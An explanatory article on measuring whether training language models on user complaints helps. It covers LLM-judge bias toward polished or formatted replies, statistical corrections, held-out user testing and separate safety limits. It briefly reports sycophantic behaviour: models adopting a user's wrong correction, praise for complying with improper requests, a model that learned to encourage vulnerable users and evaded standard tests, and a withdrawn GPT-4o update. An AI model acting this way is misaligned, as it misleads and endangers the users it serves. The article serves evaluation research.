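Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions without receiving the complaint. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the revision made without the complaint in 37.8 per cent of cases and the one made with it in 27.2 per cent. The rest were ties. These preferences could be reasonable, since both revisions had usually fixed the error. The researchers therefore looked at the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed it.

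| Cases and revising model | Number | Prefers corrected reply | Prefers uncorrected reply | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge could recognise the errors when nothing else differed, preferring o3's original answer to the faulty copy at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every type of error. But two revisions differ in many other ways. Those made without a complaint contained relatively more changes of style, which may have led the judge to prefer them despite the remaining error.

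*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) also supports this explanation. It tested five LLM judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for two human annotators. Three of the five also favoured longer answers, while the order of the answers hardly mattered.

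Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose another cause, that a model has trouble judging what it can't correct. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare Qwen's revisions in cases where only one had fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7 per cent of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72.2 per cent when it had needed the complaint. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers that they would also have given.

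But some errors may just be harder both to fix and to notice. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven judges did better on questions they could answer, largely because the answers they were judging on those questions were also more often right. The judge also didn't fail in every test, choosing the corrected reply 95.2 per cent of the time in a smaller one where a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote the revisions.

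### How much the newer study settles

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that biased evaluation explains why Liu and colleagues found so little benefit from complaints. Their results show that a judge can overlook a real correction, but their measure of what counts as a correction also has problems.

That measure also relies on a model's judgment, because Gemini 3.1 Pro received the complaint and decided whether the revision addressed it. This favours revisions written with the complaint in the prompt, which is reasonable for planted errors because the complaint is known to be right. But a real user may be wrong, and a model that replaces a correct date with the user's wrong one could count as having fixed the problem.

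Human checks confirm the difference. Agreement between the model's verdicts and human ones had a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real cases, not far above chance. The finding that the judge preferred the corrected reply in only 34 per cent of real cases depends on those verdicts. Suppose half of the 215 cases were misclassified, and the judge chose the supposedly corrected reply in 13 per cent of these and 55 per cent of the others. The overall figure would be

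0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 55 = 34 per cent

In this example, the judge would be no worse on real cases than on planted ones, so the 54.6 per cent figure for planted errors is better evidence that the judge is biased.

Liu and colleagues compared a revision with a fresh attempt, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared revisions of the same earlier reply made with and without the complaint. A complaint could help a model repair a bad draft even if starting over would work better.

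Finally, Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model. They expect their findings to hold in training, but a revision only has to satisfy one user, whereas training changes how the model answers everyone. The WildBench losses suggest that satisfying one user can conflict with answering others well, although GPT-4's biases may also have affected those scores.

### Checking the fault itself

A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing for the fault that users complained about instead of asking a judge which reply is better. If the model was trained on the complaint "I said YES or NO only", a program can send it a few hundred new questions with instructions to answer in one word, then check whether each reply is one word and whether it is correct. The developer should also include questions that need an explanation, such as whether two medicines are safe together, to make sure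 the model hasn't started answering everything with one word.

If a program can't check the fault, an LLM judge can answer a narrow question, such as whether the reply gives the right notice period, with the correct answer in its prompt. Planted errors can then measure how reliable the judge is. Suppose it accepts 95 per cent of replies known to be correct and 30 per cent of those known to be wrong. If it accepts 75 per cent of the new model's replies, the share that is really correct is about

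(0.75 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.69

This correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the model's real ones. Removing formatting and using a judge from another company can reduce bias. People should still review a sample, because the most reliable setup that Soumik tested on human comparisons agreed with people only 71 per cent of the time.

A test for one fault doesn't reveal new faults elsewhere. Even the human annotators who read the revisions in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study couldn't rule out that the changes had introduced new errors.

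### Testing on people the model hasn't learned from

Before training, the developer should set aside some users for testing and keep all their conversations out of the training data. If it splits the data by conversation instead, the same person's requests and tastes can appear in both training and testing. A model that has learned what a few frequent users like would then seem to have improved for everyone.

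Results also need averaging by user, because one person's conversations tend to turn out alike. If 100 people contribute ten conversations each, and the correlation between results for the same person is 0.3, the 1,000 conversations are worth about as much as

1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 270

conversations with different people. A margin of error calculated from 1,000 would be too small.

This test still misses people who gave up on the product or opted out. Replaying held-out users' old messages also can't show how those users would respond to the new model's replies, so the developer eventually needs a live trial.

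### Retraining without the complaints

To find out whether the complaints helped, the developer has to train other versions of the model without them. Each version below adds one thing to the one above it.

| Version | What the difference from the version above shows |
|---|---|
| No further training | – |
| Fresh attempts at random requests | The effect of training on new replies |
| Fresh attempts at requests that drew complaints | Whether complaints help to choose requests |
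| Revisions of the old replies | The effect of including the old reply |
| Revisions with a notice that the user was unhappy | The effect of knowing that something was wrong |
| Revisions with the actual complaint | The effect of what the user wrote |

All the trained versions need the same number of examples, the same model to write them and several training runs. Liu and colleagues trained the equivalent of the second, third and last versions. Mistral's WildBench score fell from 51.7 with fresh attempts to 31.8 with revisions, and the old replies, the complaints or both could have caused the drop.

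Kleine Buening and colleagues reported that hindsight self-distillation led to gains on standard tests. This method needs a different control because it doesn't produce new replies. A developer could shuffle the follow-up messages between conversations and train again. If the scores rose just as much, the gains couldn't be due to what users wrote about particular replies.

Such comparisons are expensive, and their results may not carry over to another model or a larger log. They also detect only the differences that the chosen tests measure. If the judge scoring every version favors polish, the version with the most polished replies will score highest.

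### Keeping truth and safety out of the average

Truthfulness and safety need separate scores and limits set before training. If helpfulness rises by four points and truthfulness falls by two, their average rises by one, and the developer may release a model that gives more wrong answers. Training on user reactions increases this risk because, as Liu and colleagues found, users sometimes praise a model for complying with an improper request.

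To test truthfulness, the developer can ask the model questions with known answers, including some in which the user confidently suggests a wrong answer. Safety tests should resemble the conversations in the training data, because Williams and colleagues found that standard tests missed a model that had learned to encourage vulnerable users.

Detecting rare failures takes many tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 / *n* (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Passing 300 tests is compatible with one failure in every 100 conversations. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for false beliefs in one in 1,300 of Claude's conversations, and ruling out a failure rate that high would take about 3,900 tests without a failure. Even 3,900 tests would miss a problem that arises only with a kind of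 user the tests don't include.

### Following up on the results

Passing these tests justifies a small live trial, in which the developer assigns users at random to the old or the new model. Users' immediate reactions shouldn't decide the outcome, since OpenAI's A/B tests favoured a GPT-4o update that it later had to withdraw. Before the trial starts, the developer should choose results to check later, such as whether code still passes its tests after a month, whether a booking existed when the traveller arrived, or whether the user had to ask someone else to fix the work.

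Some of these results are already in a company's records, but it has to ask users about others. It can invite a random sample from each group, including users who rated nothing at the time, and check whether the groups reply at similar rates. If the new model has driven away its most dissatisfied users, the remaining users' answers will make it look better than it is.

Follow-ups will still miss harm that users never discover, such as not claiming a deposit because they were wrongly told they couldn't get it back. To find such cases, an expert has to check a sample of the advice, including advice that nobody complained about.
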